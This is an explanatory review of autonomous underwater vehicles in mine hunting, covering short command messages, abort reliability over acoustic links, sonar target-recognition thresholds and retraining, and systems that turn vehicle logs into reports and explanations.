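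Commands need far fewer bits than images. *NemeSys* (Abdullah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) fits a new search plan for a small AUV into a 100-bit message. Four bits select a pattern, such as parallel lanes, a circle or hovering. Up to six 8-bit numbers set details such as speed, depth and lane spacing. The remaining bits mark the start and end of the message and let the receiver correct up to two wrong bits. At 80 bits per second, the message would take 1.25 seconds to send.

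Such a short message limits what the operator can ask for. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so a lane-length setting that went up to 5 kilometres could change only in steps of about 20 metres. That is precise enough to redirect a vehicle to another part of the box, but too coarse to fill a 10-metre gap between lanes.

NemeSys is meant to receive these commands over a magnetoelectric link, which uses very low-frequency magnetic signals and a compact antenna. The paper cites earlier work that achieved 36 kbit/s over 730 metres, but none of the vehicle's own tests used the link. In simulation and in a laboratory tank, commands went straight into the control software. In open-water tests in freshwater springs, the vehicle started a script already stored on board. The tests are good evidence that an AUV can change its plan on a very short command, but not that an operator can get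 that command to a submerged vehicle.

The team reports that changing the plan took an average of under 50 milliseconds per waypoint. A circle with 36 waypoints took up to 1.62 seconds, which is still short compared with the time an acoustic message may spend in the water.

Redirecting a vehicle is riskier if the operator's information is old. The software may have added a task or moved a lane since its last status message, and a new order could cancel a pass meant to fill a gap. The review of subsea interfaces by Abdullah and colleagues lists how to divide authority safely between person and machine as an unsolved problem for language-based interfaces.

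### From an abort command to the surface

Suppose the ship has to leave early and the operator wants to recall an AUV that is 1 kilometre away and 30 metres down. A buoy relays messages to the vehicle. The operator selects "abort", and the ship sends the command to the buoy by Wi-Fi. If the buoy has drifted out of range or waves keep covering its antenna, the command does not reach the AUV. *CHAIN* reports that almost nobody has systematically studied how surface gateways such as this buoy perform in real seas.

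Under JANUS, the buoy's modem then normally checks for sound in its band before transmitting. If it detects any, it becomes less likely to transmit in the next time slot. This prevents messages from colliding, but other traffic or a noisy ship can delay an urgent command.

Once the modem starts transmitting, the packet lasts 1.1 seconds and the sound takes another 0.7 seconds to reach the vehicle. The message may still be unreadable if the vehicle is in an acoustic shadow, where the bending of sound leaves little signal, or if its own thruster noise masks the message.

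If 15 per cent of packets arrive, as in one of the 1-kilometre runs off La Spezia, a single abort command will probably fail. With *n* attempts, the chance that at least one arrives is

1 − 0.85<sup>*n*</sup>,

which passes 95 per cent at the 19th attempt. In the La Spezia trial, the lead vehicle repeated its order to change depth every 5 seconds. At that interval, 19 attempts take 90 seconds, during which an AUV on a survey travels 135 metres. The formula also assumes that each attempt is independent. A vehicle in an acoustic shadow could miss all 19.

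After receiving the packet, the vehicle has to check it for errors and confirm that it is genuine. The JANUS format is public, so an enemy could forge an abort command unless the navy adds its own authentication. The control software then has to carry out the command, and the meaning of "abort" must be defined in advance. If it means "surface here", the climb takes about a minute at half a metre per second. If it means "return to a recovery point 1 kilometre away", the vehicle needs another 11 minutes. A vehicle that is caught in a net or has taken on too much water may accept the command and still fail to surface.

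At the surface, the vehicle needs its antenna clear of the waves to get a satellite fix and report its position. It can send an acoustic reply before surfacing, but that may also be lost. If 15 per cent of messages get through in each direction, a single command and a single reply will both arrive about 2 per cent of the time. For several minutes, the operator may not know whether the vehicle has aborted successfully or been lost.

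### When the vehicle goes quiet

An AUV may be silent because it is out of range, noise has masked its messages, it has failed, or its operators set it not to transmit. Operators usually set a limit on how long the vehicle can go without contact. According to Hamilton and colleagues, a vehicle that reaches this limit normally aborts its mission and returns to a safe point where it can communicate again.

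Choosing the limit is difficult on a poor link. If the ship sends a short signal every minute and the vehicle receives 15 per cent of these signals, the chance of missing ten in a row is about 20 per cent, so a 10-minute limit would soon end a mission that was going well. Even with a 30-minute limit, there is about a 70 per cent chance that the vehicle would abort at some point in an 18.5-hour search. A much longer limit avoids this but lets a vehicle that really has lost contact carry on for longer.

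Some systems limit their transmissions to save capacity. Hamilton and colleagues describe an environmental monitoring scheme in which the vehicle transmits only at checkpoints or when its measurements differ from a prediction. The control centre then decides whether to change the mission. The checkpoints are important because silence gives the crew reason to worry only when a message is due.

A crew can also set the AUV not to transmit but leave its modem able to receive. The operator can then still send an abort, but gets no confirmation until the vehicle surfaces. This preserves some ability to intervene in waters where the vehicle has to avoid detection.

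### The costs of staying in contact

Acoustic messages can give the vehicle away. In a 2018 naval trial off Portugal, described in *In-network Collaboration for CDMA-based Reliable Underwater Acoustic Communications* (2019), the modems transmitted at 184 dB re 1 µPa at 1 m. Many commercial modems are similarly loud, according to the paper. Detecting a signal is easier than decoding it, so an enemy with good listening equipment may detect the vehicle from further away than its operators can read its messages. The vehicle's search sonar also makes noise, but usually at higher frequencies, which fade over shorter distances.

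Changing depth can reduce the risk. In the July conditions that Hamilton and colleagues modelled, a vehicle nearer the surface sends less sound beyond the area where its own side needs to hear it. But a mine-hunting AUV has to stay at a suitable height above the seabed for its sonar, so it cannot always operate at the depth that best limits this excess sound.

The energy a vehicle uses to communicate depends on how much it sends. A level of 184 decibels in all directions corresponds to about 20 watts of sound. At that power, one JANUS packet uses negligible energy, but transmitting continuously for 18.5 hours would use nearly 400 watt-hours, more than twice the capacity of the NemeSys battery, even before losses in the modem.

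The most serious drawback may be the need for a support vessel. The La Spezia trial had a navy research ship and an inflatable boat standing by. If a reliable link reaches only a few hundred metres, a crewed boat would have to follow the AUV into water that nobody has cleared, which defeats much of the purpose of sending an uncrewed vehicle. An uncrewed relay keeps people out of that water, but it adds to the operators' work. In the Scottish trial, they had to control the relay craft with separate software on another laptop while monitoring the AUV.

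## Recognising mines in sonar images

A sonar search produces far more imagery than anyone can study closely. At a resolution of 3 centimetres, covering the 2 by 5 kilometre box once produces about 11 billion pixels, enough to fill more than 5,000 computer screens. Automatic target recognition software, on board or ashore, reduces the imagery to a list of contacts.

### From echoes to a list of contacts

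Once the software has turned the echoes into an image, a fast detector searches it for possible mines. *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (Moore, Hurt and Malof, 2026) uses a detector that looks for strong echoes and cuts out a small square patch of the image around each one. A classifier, usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, then gives each patch a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the software adds the patch to the list as a contact.

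The system can miss a mine at either stage. If the mine's echo is weak, the detector may not cut it out of the image, and the classifier then never receives it. If the detector passes 90 per cent of mines and the classifier marks 85 per cent of those, only about 77 per cent reach the list. Many tests of classifiers start from patches that a detector has cut out, so their results do not count the mines that the detector missed.

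It is tempting to read a score of 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance of a mine. But the score depends on how common targets were in the training data. Moore and colleagues trained their networks on about 7 targets for every 30 patches of clutter, meaning harmless objects and seabed features. Their validation data had 1 target for every 159. Even a score that is accurate for the training mix needs correcting for the real one:

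real odds = score odds × (real ratio of targets to clutter) / (training ratio).

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. With 1 target per 159 patches of clutter, the real odds are 9 × (1/159) / (7/30), or about 0.24 to 1, which is a 20 per cent chance. The score still ranks the patches in the same order, so a threshold can work, but an analyst who reads the score as a probability will be much too confident.

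### What the threshold trades away

Suppose the 10-square-kilometre box holds 5 mines, and the software marks 4 of them along with 20 false contacts per square kilometre. That makes 204 contacts, of which about 2 per cent are mines. The table shows how a stricter or looser threshold might change these results. The numbers are illustrative, based on an analyst taking 30 seconds per image and a tethered vehicle taking 30 minutes per object.

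| Threshold | Mines marked | False contacts | Share that are mines | Analyst's time | Tethered vehicle's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 of 5 | 50 | 5.7% | 27 minutes | 27 hours |
| Middle | 4 of 5 | 200 | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 102 hours |
| Loose | 5 of 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 8.4 hours | 503 hours |

Loosening the threshold from the middle setting finds the fifth mine but adds 800 false contacts. Checking these would take a tethered vehicle about 400 hours but an analyst less than 7, so a loose threshold makes sense if a person screens the images first. It makes much less sense on an AUV that turns back to photograph every contact, because 1,005 inspections at ten minutes each would take a week.

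Navies usually favour a loose threshold because the consequences of missing a mine are so serious, according to Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. If the vehicle is to act on the contacts it detects, the crew has to choose the threshold before launch. Analysts can lower it after recovery and run the software again if the vehicle kept the full sonar record, but they will not have the second passes that the vehicle would have made at the lower threshold.

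### Recent results at sea

In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers*, Zimmerman, Bobe and colleagues (2026) tested several networks on synthetic aperture sonar images from 26 missions in places not covered by the training data. The 67,083 patches included 431 targets. With the threshold set to mark 85 per cent of the targets, their main network produced about 640 false alarms, so roughly 36 per cent of its marks were targets.

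This result is far better than the 2 per cent in the example almost entirely because targets were more common. The network wrongly marked just under 1 per cent of the clutter. If the example box produced 20,000 patches, the same error rate would give about 190 false contacts alongside 4 mines, so again only about 2 per cent of the contacts would be mines. Zimmerman and colleagues count false alarms per patch, not per square kilometre, so a planner would need to know how many patches a given seabed produces to convert their result into hours of inspection.

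They also used the test targets to set the threshold, which no crew can do. When they set thresholds using separate missions instead, the networks found between 77 and 93 per cent of the test targets. One network found 83 per cent overall, but between 69 and 91 per cent depending on which of three sonar platforms had recorded the images. All three types of network they compared did best on the same platform, which suggests that the surveys differed more than the software did. A planner who used the overall figure in a risk calculation could be badly wrong about a particular search. A looser threshold would find more targets, but false alarms rose steeply once a network marked more than about 90 per cent of them.

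Moore and colleagues trained networks on synthetic aperture sonar images from two sites and tested them on a third, then rotated the sites. They measured average precision, which is the share of patches marked as targets that really are targets, averaged over thresholds from strict to loose. Their best network scored 90 out of 100, against 55 and 57 for two smaller networks from earlier research. The test images had the same mix of 7 targets to 30 patches of clutter, which favours high scores, so the ranking is more useful than the scores.

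A larger network may also be too slow to run during a dive, as NATO's newer detector was on MUSCLE in 2022.

### Unfamiliar seabeds and scarce examples

A neural network learns whatever separates targets from clutter in its training images, including features unrelated to mines. If most of the training mines lay on smooth sand, the network may treat smooth sand as evidence of a mine. *Supervised Contrastive Machine Unlearning of Background Bias in Sonar Image Classification* (2025) calls this background bias and argues that researchers have neglected it. All of Moore and colleagues' networks classified their training patches almost perfectly, so their errors at the third site were largely failures to generalise beyond the training data.

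The objects themselves also vary. A rock outcrop can produce the same bright patch and shadow as a mine, and rocks differ from area to area. Marine Technology News' *Researchers Improving Collaboration Between Divers and AUVs* describes a tyre so overgrown with mussels that it no longer looks like a tyre. A mine that has been in the water for months could presumably become just as hard to recognise.

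More varied training data would help, but labelled sonar images of mines are scarce. Zimmerman and colleagues' 106 training missions contained only 2,791 targets among 336,298 patches. Confirming what each object was can also require a camera or a diver. Navies keep many of their images secret, and public collections such as *SCTD 3.0* (2026), a large dataset from real marine surveys, cannot replace images of an enemy's latest mine. Researchers often insert computer-generated mines into real images of the seabed instead. This makes the labels certain, but the mines are only as realistic as the computer model.

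Every network that Moore and colleagues compared did better when it was first trained on ordinary photographs than when it was trained from scratch. Photographs also worked better than radar or ultrasound images, which look more like sonar. Moore and colleagues suspect this is because the photograph collection is much larger and more varied. But the network still has to adapt to sonar. In Zimmerman and colleagues' test, a network trained only on photographs, with a simple classifier on top, produced 3,555 false alarms at the 85 per cent setting. Training a small set of added weights, equal to 0.26 per cent of the network, cut this to about 630.

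*BenthicDINO* (2026) reports a harder transfer. Its network was trained on side-scan images of seabed habitats, with no man-made structures among them. The researchers used it to outline shipwrecks in Lake Huron that an AUV had recorded with a different sonar. The overlap between its outlines and the true ones was 42 per cent of their combined area, slightly better than the 41 per cent from a standard network trained on the shipwreck images. This result is encouraging for transfer, but the outlines were still poor, and a shipwreck is much larger than a mine.

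A crew can check the software's performance in a new area by laying dummy mines and counting how many it marks. The check is useful but imprecise. If the software marks 17 of 20 dummies, the estimated detection rate is 85 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 62 to 97 per cent. The dummies also have to resemble the mines the enemy has laid.

### Retraining between missions

Navies can retrain the software on data from the new area, but this used to take the US Navy up to six months. Verdict reports that in 2022 the Navy began working with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, because the Navy's models were inaccurate and slow to adapt. Their programme is called Project AMMO. Latent AI, one of its five original suppliers, quotes the unit's Alex Campbell on the need for software that works in both the Red Sea and the waters off Hawaii.

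The project's software combines data from side-scan sonar, cameras and other sensors. It also tracks how well each recognition model performs in the field, so engineers can find a model's failures, retrain it and send the corrected version to the vehicles. At an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy cut the time an update takes by 97 per cent, to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*.

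The Navy has since spent much more on the idea. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) describes an award to Domino Data Lab, another of the suppliers, and its partners. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026) reports that the company won a further contract worth up to $99.7 million in April 2026. Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, said that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year.

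These figures measure speed, not accuracy. The accuracy of an updated model depends on its labels, which can be incomplete. If analysts review only the contacts that the software marked, the new training data will include its false alarms but none of the mines it missed. The retrained model may then raise fewer false alarms while still missing the same mines, so it would appear to have improved.

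Retraining can also make a model worse at recognising older mines, and it changes the model's scores, so the old threshold may not suit the new version. Kongsberg says it adds new mine types to its recognition software, SITAR, through "controlled retraining processes". Testing each version on both old and new mines is the sensible way to control these changes, but a navy that wants an update within days must also complete the tests in that time.

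### How analysts use the marks

People still check much of what the software marks. Mishra (2026), in *Undersea drones*, quotes an unnamed specialist who says that AI classification needs human validation in critical missions. Seapower Magazine's *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026) describes a commercial AUV fleet in which people also review what the software marks.

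Researchers have long expected people and software to perform better together than alone. Williams, Couillard and Dugelay (2014), in *On human perception and automatic target recognition*, tried several ways of dividing the work on data from a mine-search exercise at sea and saw potential for significant gains. Tellez (2019), in *Human-in-the-loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition*, gave expert operators and algorithms the same sonar images from exercises off Belgium and divided the images using a map of seabed difficulty. A companion study, *Underwater threat recognition*, also considered image resolution and concluded that the software could extend what operators do.

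Later experiments are less encouraging. Knocton and colleagues found that people using software to find mines in sonar images did no better than the people or the software alone. They tested 70 people from a university, none of them sonar operators. The software was correct on 83 per cent of the images. After some practice, the participants were correct on 84 per cent without it and 81 or 82 per cent with it.

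The researchers also changed the software's threshold partway through while keeping its overall accuracy the same. At the strict setting it missed 22 per cent of the mines and raised false alarms on 12 per cent of the empty images; at the loose setting it missed 10 per cent and raised false alarms on 24 per cent. Participants who did not know about the change became more willing to report a mine when the software did. Those who had been told stayed about as cautious as before and trusted the software more, though they were not significantly more accurate. Half of the images contained a mine, far more than at sea, so the results may not hold there, but telling analysts about a new threshold is easy.

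Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, had 36 active-duty service members trained for the task search real sonar recordings with artificial targets added. When alert, the participants found 79 per cent of the main targets both with and without software marking possible targets. They took an average of 103 minutes with the marks and 89 without, though the evidence for a real difference was weak. Smith and colleagues withheld the software's own hit rate for security reasons, so their results don't show whether it would have found more targets than the participants.

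The participants accepted about a quarter of the software's wrong marks and rejected about a fifth of its correct ones. Smith and colleagues consider this reasonably well judged, but an analyst with the same error rates would pass on about 50 false contacts and 3.2 of the 4 marked mines from the 204 contacts in the example box. The list would be about a quarter as long, but the share of the box's mines on it would fall from 80 to 64 per cent. Overreliance on the software wastes the disposal team's time, while wrongly rejecting a mark can leave a mine in the channel.

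The fifth mine has no mark, so an analyst who only works through the list cannot find it. Searching the rest of the imagery is the work that the software was meant to save. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people stopped searching once they had found a target, or overlooked unexpected targets because they relied on automatic marks. People also tend to give up sooner when targets are rare, and a real analyst may go through an entire dataset without seeing a mine. Smith and colleagues' own experiment does not measure how often marks caused people to miss unmarked targets, so the size of this effect in mine hunting is uncertain.

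Fatigue affected the participants' judgement more than their detection. After about 24 hours awake, they still found 78 per cent of the main targets. But their average confidence in false detections had risen from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale, while their confidence in correct detections had not changed. Commanders use such ratings to decide what to send to investigate a contact. The study had no overnight session without the software, so the steady detection rate is not evidence that the software's marks protected participants against tiredness.

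### Showing which part of the image mattered

Some researchers want to give analysts a reason for each mark. The usual method is a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the classifier's score. One way to make one is to hide parts of the image and see how the score changes. Suppose a contact scores 0.9. If hiding its shadow lowers the score to 0.3 and hiding the surrounding sand lowers it only to 0.88, the score depended mainly on the shadow. The reverse result would suggest background bias.

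*Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Nambiar, 2024) applies LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's output, to sonar images. LIME hides many combinations of image regions and fits a simple model to the classifier's scores to estimate how much each region matters. Other methods, such as Grad-CAM, locate the important regions from the network's internal signals.

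Researchers can test whether a map is faithful by removing the parts of the image it ranks highest and checking that the classifier's score drops quickly. In the master's dissertation *Can we trust this prediction?*, Van Looy (2025) compared three methods on 20 sonar images. Grad-CAM and the related Score-CAM gave clearer maps than LIME. All three methods gave more faithful and more focused maps for the more accurate of two classifiers. This is awkward for mine hunting, because an analyst most needs an explanation when the classifier performs poorly.

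Even a faithful heat map may not help the person looking at it. *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024) reports user tests in which operators classified sonar images with different levels of assistance, from none to software with heat maps. The heat maps slowed the operators down and did not improve their classifications, although half of the operators saw some use in them. This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it counts against routinely giving analysts heat maps. Smith and colleagues suggest showing the software's confidence in each mark instead, but they are also unsure whether this would help.

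Heat maps may be more useful to the engineers who build the classifier. If the maps for many contacts highlight sand ripples instead of the objects, the engineers have found a fault to correct before the next mission. An analyst with hundreds of contacts to check is less likely to spot this pattern, and will normally see no map for a mine that the software failed to mark.

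## Producing explanations of what the vehicle did and why

When an AUV comes back, its crew recover its logs along with the sonar data. The logs record positions, headings, depths, active behaviours and faults. They are slow to read, so researchers have written software that turns them into text.

The text can either report what happened, for example that the vehicle left its lane at a certain time, or explain why the control software made the vehicle leave. An analyst can check a report against the log, but the log may not contain the reason.

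### One detour in three forms

Suppose an AUV is running east along a lane in the 2 by 5 kilometre box at 1.5 metres per second. It turns 18 degrees to the left, travels out to 30 metres north of the lane, and rejoins it 180 metres further on.

| Form | Content |
|---|---|
| Log | 14:32:20: heading changes from 090 to 072, behaviour changes from "survey" to "replanned transit", obstacle flag on. 14:33:23: 30 metres north of lane, heading changes to 108. 14:34:26: on lane, heading 090, behaviour "survey". |
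| Report | The vehicle left its lane for 2 minutes 6 seconds, went up to 30 metres north of it, then rejoined it and finished the survey. |
| Explanation | The vehicle left its lane to avoid an obstacle. |

With the lanes in pairs, this detour leaves at least one strip of seabed, up to 20 metres wide, unseen. The crew can locate the lost coverage from the report alone, but they need the explanation to stop it happening again. If a rock was in the way, for example, they can move the lane.

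An explanation can fit every entry in the log and still be wrong. Suppose a vehicle misses a strip of seabed because of a misplaced keep-out zone, but its obstacle flag happens to come on at the same moment and the explanation given is an obstacle. A crew that believed this would leave the misplaced zone in the next plan, and the next vehicle would miss the same strip.

### Narrative debriefs

*The Design and Implementation of a System for the Automatic Generation of Narrative Debriefs* (Johnson, 2011) describes an early attempt at automatic debriefs from Heriot-Watt University. The software turned the logs of several simulated AUVs into a spoken story with an animated replay, on the idea that people absorb and remember a story more easily than a list of events.

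The simulated vehicles ran planning software that logged its goals, its planned actions and what the sensors detected. The debriefing software loaded these logs into a database, then linked the events by cause and purpose. For instance, it linked a sonar detection to the new goal of examining the object, and that goal to the plan that followed.

Next, the software chose the order in which to tell the events. Johnson treated this as a travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, with events in place of cities. A jump in time, cause or purpose between two events added to the distance, and putting an event before its cause carried a heavy penalty. Finally, the software wrote the sentences and added background facts that the listener had not heard recently.

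Because the planner had logged its goals, the debrief could give the actual purposes of the vehicles' actions, and to that extent it was an explanation as well as a report.

The story order delayed the report of a mine in the mine-hunting scenario. The software tended to finish describing one chain of events before starting another, so it reported that an AUV had finished examining a contact and met its goal, and only then that the camera had found a mine 26 seconds earlier. In a longer scenario, 14 statements came between the end of an examination and the report of the mine, and a listener could easily have concluded in the meantime that the contact was harmless. Johnson pointed out that repeating the detection would help, but the method could mention each event only once.

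Johnson ran three small experiments. Twelve people compared the story with a strictly chronological version, and six compared it with a replay they controlled, which resembled the commercial software of the time. Five AUV specialists each saw one version of a more complex mission. Everyone then watched a short animated film before writing down what they remembered of the mission, so they had to rely on long-term memory.

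The story improved recall overall, but the evidence for mine hunting was weak. Johnson scored recall by rewarding correct facts and penalising invented ones. In an offshore maintenance scenario, people who heard the story scored significantly higher than those who saw either alternative (p = 0.03 for both). In the mine scenario, the differences were not significant (p = 0.80 and 0.74). They remained so (p = 0.20 and 0.23) after Johnson excluded a participant who had come straight from a long-haul flight and remembered an AUV that did not exist. Participants had the least trouble with this scenario, so there was less room for improvement.

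Participants also found the timing of events clearer in the chronological version. In the second experiment, three of the six participants preferred the story and the other three preferred to control the replay. One participant in the first experiment said that if events were presented out of order, "I want to be in control of it". For a mine search, chronological order with causes noted alongside seems safer.

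### Reports from noisy logs

Johnson's simulated logs named every action. With a real navigation log, software may have to work out from a wobbly line of positions whether the vehicle was surveying or inspecting something. *Talking Autonomous Vehicles*, by Hastie, Liu and colleagues, describes a system called REGIME that does this.

REGIME takes the mission plan, the navigation log, and the log of events and faults as input. A set of rules divides the vehicle's track into a sequence of wide-area surveys and close inspections of single objects. An algorithm then aligns this sequence with the planned one. If an inspection appears in the track but not in the plan, REGIME reports it as unplanned. Separate modules describe completed tasks, aborts, faults such as thruster errors, and suspicious data such as sudden jumps in position.

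Hastie and colleagues transcribed the true events of each mission by hand and calculated

accuracy = 1 − (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of true events, *S* the number that REGIME mislabelled, *D* the number it missed and *I* the number it invented. If a mission had ten events, and REGIME missed one and invented another, its accuracy would be 80 per cent.

| Missions | Event accuracy | Missions with no errors |
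|---|---|---|
| 215 real, REMUS software | 79.4% | 78.6% |
| 28 real, Neptune software | 100% | 100% |
| Simulated, no keep-out zones | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulated, with keep-out zones | 94.6% | 84.0% |

The perfect score means little, because the developers tuned the rules on those 28 missions. REGIME made at least one error in about 46 of the 215 REMUS missions, which are a better guide to its performance at sea. It also did worse in simulation when the plan included keep-out zones, which its developers had not designed it to handle. The detour in the example would therefore be hard to explain even in the report.

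Fifteen software engineers and operators who worked with AUVs then tried the system. Some saw only the text, and others saw it beside a map. Both groups rated it highly, and the group with the map seemed to understand better what the vehicle was doing, but the sample was too small for a statistical test. Some participants wanted to know where each piece of information came from. This would be worth adding because an analyst could then check a doubtful sentence against the log entry behind it.

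In earlier interviews and trials, people wanted different reports depending on their jobs. Operations managers wanted a brief account of everything, maintenance crews wanted to know what had gone wrong, and the people who processed the data wanted to know whether it was valid.

### Reasons from an expert who thinks aloud

The next system from Heriot-Watt and SeeByte was MIRIAM, the chat program used in the Scottish sea loch trial. It built on REGIME and could also answer "why" and "why not" questions. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) describe where its reasons came from in *Explain Yourself*.

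An expert watched videos of missions and explained aloud why the vehicle behaved as it did. The team turned these remarks into a decision tree. When an operator asks a question, MIRIAM compares the tree with the mission so far and lists the reasons that fit. It labels each reason as high confidence (above 80 per cent), medium (40 to 80) or low (below 40).

For example, a vehicle spiralling upwards might be heading for the surface to get a satellite fix, or rising to a safe depth of 5 metres before a transit. At first, MIRIAM gives both reasons with medium confidence. When the operator asks again later, it has more data and gives only the satellite fix, with high confidence. If the operator asks why a vehicle is *not* getting a fix, MIRIAM may answer that the plan forbids fixes during the current transit.

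This method needs no access to the control software's internals, so it can be used with either rules or neural networks. For the detour, an expert who had seen vehicles avoid both rocks and keep-out zones would probably have mentioned both. MIRIAM could then give both reasons, which would at least prompt the crew to check the zone.

However, the tree contains what the expert thinks the software does. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues expected the explanations to suit operators because the expert came from the same group of users. But if the expert and the operators share a mistaken belief about the vehicle, an explanation based on it will sound especially convincing. The confidence level would not reveal the mistake, because it only ranks reasons that the expert thought of.

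The paper also mentions informal feedback that phrases such as "it is likely" may reduce users' confidence in the system. The team took this as a possible argument against such wording in critical situations. But operators should have less confidence in a reason that is uncertain.

Errors in the data also carry over into the answers. Robb and colleagues reported that in the sea loch, MIRIAM relayed the plan and objectives correctly but had trouble with the vehicle's position, because the real vehicle's messages used a different format from the simulator's. Any explanation that relied on the position could have been wrong.

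### Several reasons, tersely worded

In *Explainable Autonomy* (2018), Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues tested how many reasons MIRIAM should give and how detailed they should be. They divided 21 people who worked with AUV software in industry and academia, including some operators, into three groups of seven. Each person watched three videos in which an operator asked MIRIAM about a vehicle, then rated their own understanding from 1 to 7.

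A brief explanation was that the vehicle was taking a satellite fix. The detailed version added that it did this at the start of a survey to improve the data.

| Reasons shown | Understanding of how AUVs work | Understanding of what the AUV was doing | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several, detailed | 5.05 | 5.57 | 77% |
| One, detailed | 4.81 | 5.19 | 68% |
| Several, brief | 5.57 | 6.14 | 72% |

The group that saw several brief reasons gave significantly higher ratings for both kinds of understanding, but the differences in trust were not significant. In one video, MIRIAM's most likely reason changed as more data arrived. This lowered ratings most in the single-reason group, whose members had never seen the other possibility and may have taken the change as a reversal.

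The result is plausible for people who already know AUVs well and do not need the extra detail, but it is less certain than it looks. The averages pool three ratings from each person, and the significance tests overstated the evidence if they treated these ratings as independent. The single-reason group also improved with each video and finished with the highest ratings for how AUVs work.

More importantly, participants rated their own understanding, and nobody tested it. A fluent but false explanation could have received the same ratings. The study is therefore good evidence about how to word an explanation, but not about whether the explanation is true.

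### Trees learned from the vehicle's behaviour

Interviewing an expert takes time, and a new version of the control software may require another interview. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning the decision tree from recorded behaviour instead. It uses knowledge distillation, which trains a simple model to reproduce the decisions of a complicated one. The resulting surrogate model is a readable stand-in for the real software.

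One program that explains a vehicle's behaviour first records the behaviour selected by the control software and the vehicle's state, including its battery level, location, speed, objectives and any exclusion zones. It then learns a tree of conditions that predicts the behaviour from the state. During a mission, it finds the path through the tree that best matches the incoming data and reduces that path to three items, such as "obstacle avoidance", "obstacle found" and the time. A language generator turns these into a sentence.

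The team tested this in simulation, with a vehicle planning its way around a field of obstacles. They wrote that the tree correctly captured the main changes in behaviour, but they gave no accuracy figures.

The 2023 framework from Gavriilidis and colleagues supplied explanations of the vehicle's behaviour. They ran ten simulated missions, averaging 22.5 minutes each. At each of 5,056 moments, they recorded the active behaviour and the five variables described earlier, such as the current objective and whether there was an obstacle. They then trained five kinds of model to predict the behaviour from those variables.

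A readable decision tree with at most 15 end points was correct 89.8 per cent of the time, and a more flexible neural network 89.9 per cent. The small difference suggests that missing inputs limited the accuracy. The tree took 25 seconds to train, so engineers could easily update it when they changed the control software, if they had new recordings.

In the river trial with surface vessels, the tree was correct for 99 per cent of 1,331 recorded moments. This test was easier in one respect, because the vessels never used the "hold position" behaviour. The errors were all confusions between surveying and transit.

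The framework explains a prediction by using Shapley values to estimate how much each variable contributed to it. These values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. Suppose a model gives obstacle avoidance a 5 per cent probability with no information about the current moment. The probability rises to 65 per cent given only that the obstacle flag is on, 25 per cent given only the kind of progress, and 95 per cent given both. The flag adds 60 percentage points if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 65 points. The progress variable gets (20 + 30) / 2 = 25 points. Together they account for the full rise of 90 points, and the explanation would list the obstacle as the main cause.

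These values describe the surrogate, which may work differently from the vehicle's software. In one example from Gavriilidis and colleagues, the vessel had started its survey, but the progress variable led the surrogate to produce a false explanation. The tree had used three variables to reach its prediction, but the Shapley values credited only the current objective, so the two methods also gave different accounts of how the surrogate worked.

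The choice of variables matters just as much. The 2022 version listed exclusion zones among its inputs, but the five variables in the 2023 version do not include them. In the detour example, the 2023 surrogate could attribute the detour to the obstacle but never to the exclusion zone, however much data it was trained on.

### Language models that read mission logs

Large language models, the technology behind modern chatbots, can answer a wider range of questions. In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024) trained three of them to explain logged states from simulated surface and underwater vehicles. The models generated answers to questions about why a vehicle did something, why it did not do something else, and what it would do if its state changed.

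The training data contained 8,051 examples. An older language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, had written the explanations from the vehicle states and some sample answers. The team then checked whether the trained models mentioned the right headings, speeds, landmarks and behaviours. One of their measures was

precision = correct mentions / all mentions.

The best model, Mistral-7B, scored between 86 and 90 per cent, depending on the type of question. Some unmatched details may not have been mistakes, since an answer about an alternative action may have to mention things that did not happen.

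This measure detects a wrong speed or an invented landmark, but not a wrong reason. The sentence "the vehicle turned north to avoid an obstacle" would get full marks because it matches the heading and the obstacle flag in the example log, even if the vehicle actually turned because of the keep-out zone.

The team also tested the explanations on 21 people from the robotics industry and academia, most of them familiar with autonomous vehicles. Participants watched simulated missions and answered multiple-choice questions that tested what they had understood, which the 2018 study did not do. They answered 76 per cent of the questions correctly with explanations of why the vehicle acted, 70 per cent with "why not" explanations and 60 per cent with "what if" explanations.

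Participants would have scored 33 per cent by guessing. But the study had no group without explanations, so some of the correct answers may have come from watching the video. The best type of explanation also depended on the question. After "why" explanations, participants correctly answered every question about the vehicle's decisions, but only 47 per cent of those about where things were. With either of the other two types, they answered about 77 per cent of the location questions correctly.

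In a second test, participants chose the explanation they liked best. They picked sentences from experts' templates 70 per cent of the time and the language model's 15 per cent, but each question offered two template sentences and only one from the model. When participants chose either a template or the model, they chose a template 82 per cent of the time, compared with the 67 per cent expected if they had picked at random. The preference for templates is probably real but weaker than the 70 and 15 per cent figures suggest.

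In the doctoral thesis *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, Gavriilidis (2025) brought together the surrogate and language-model work and reported that both approximated the control software with "satisfactory" performance.

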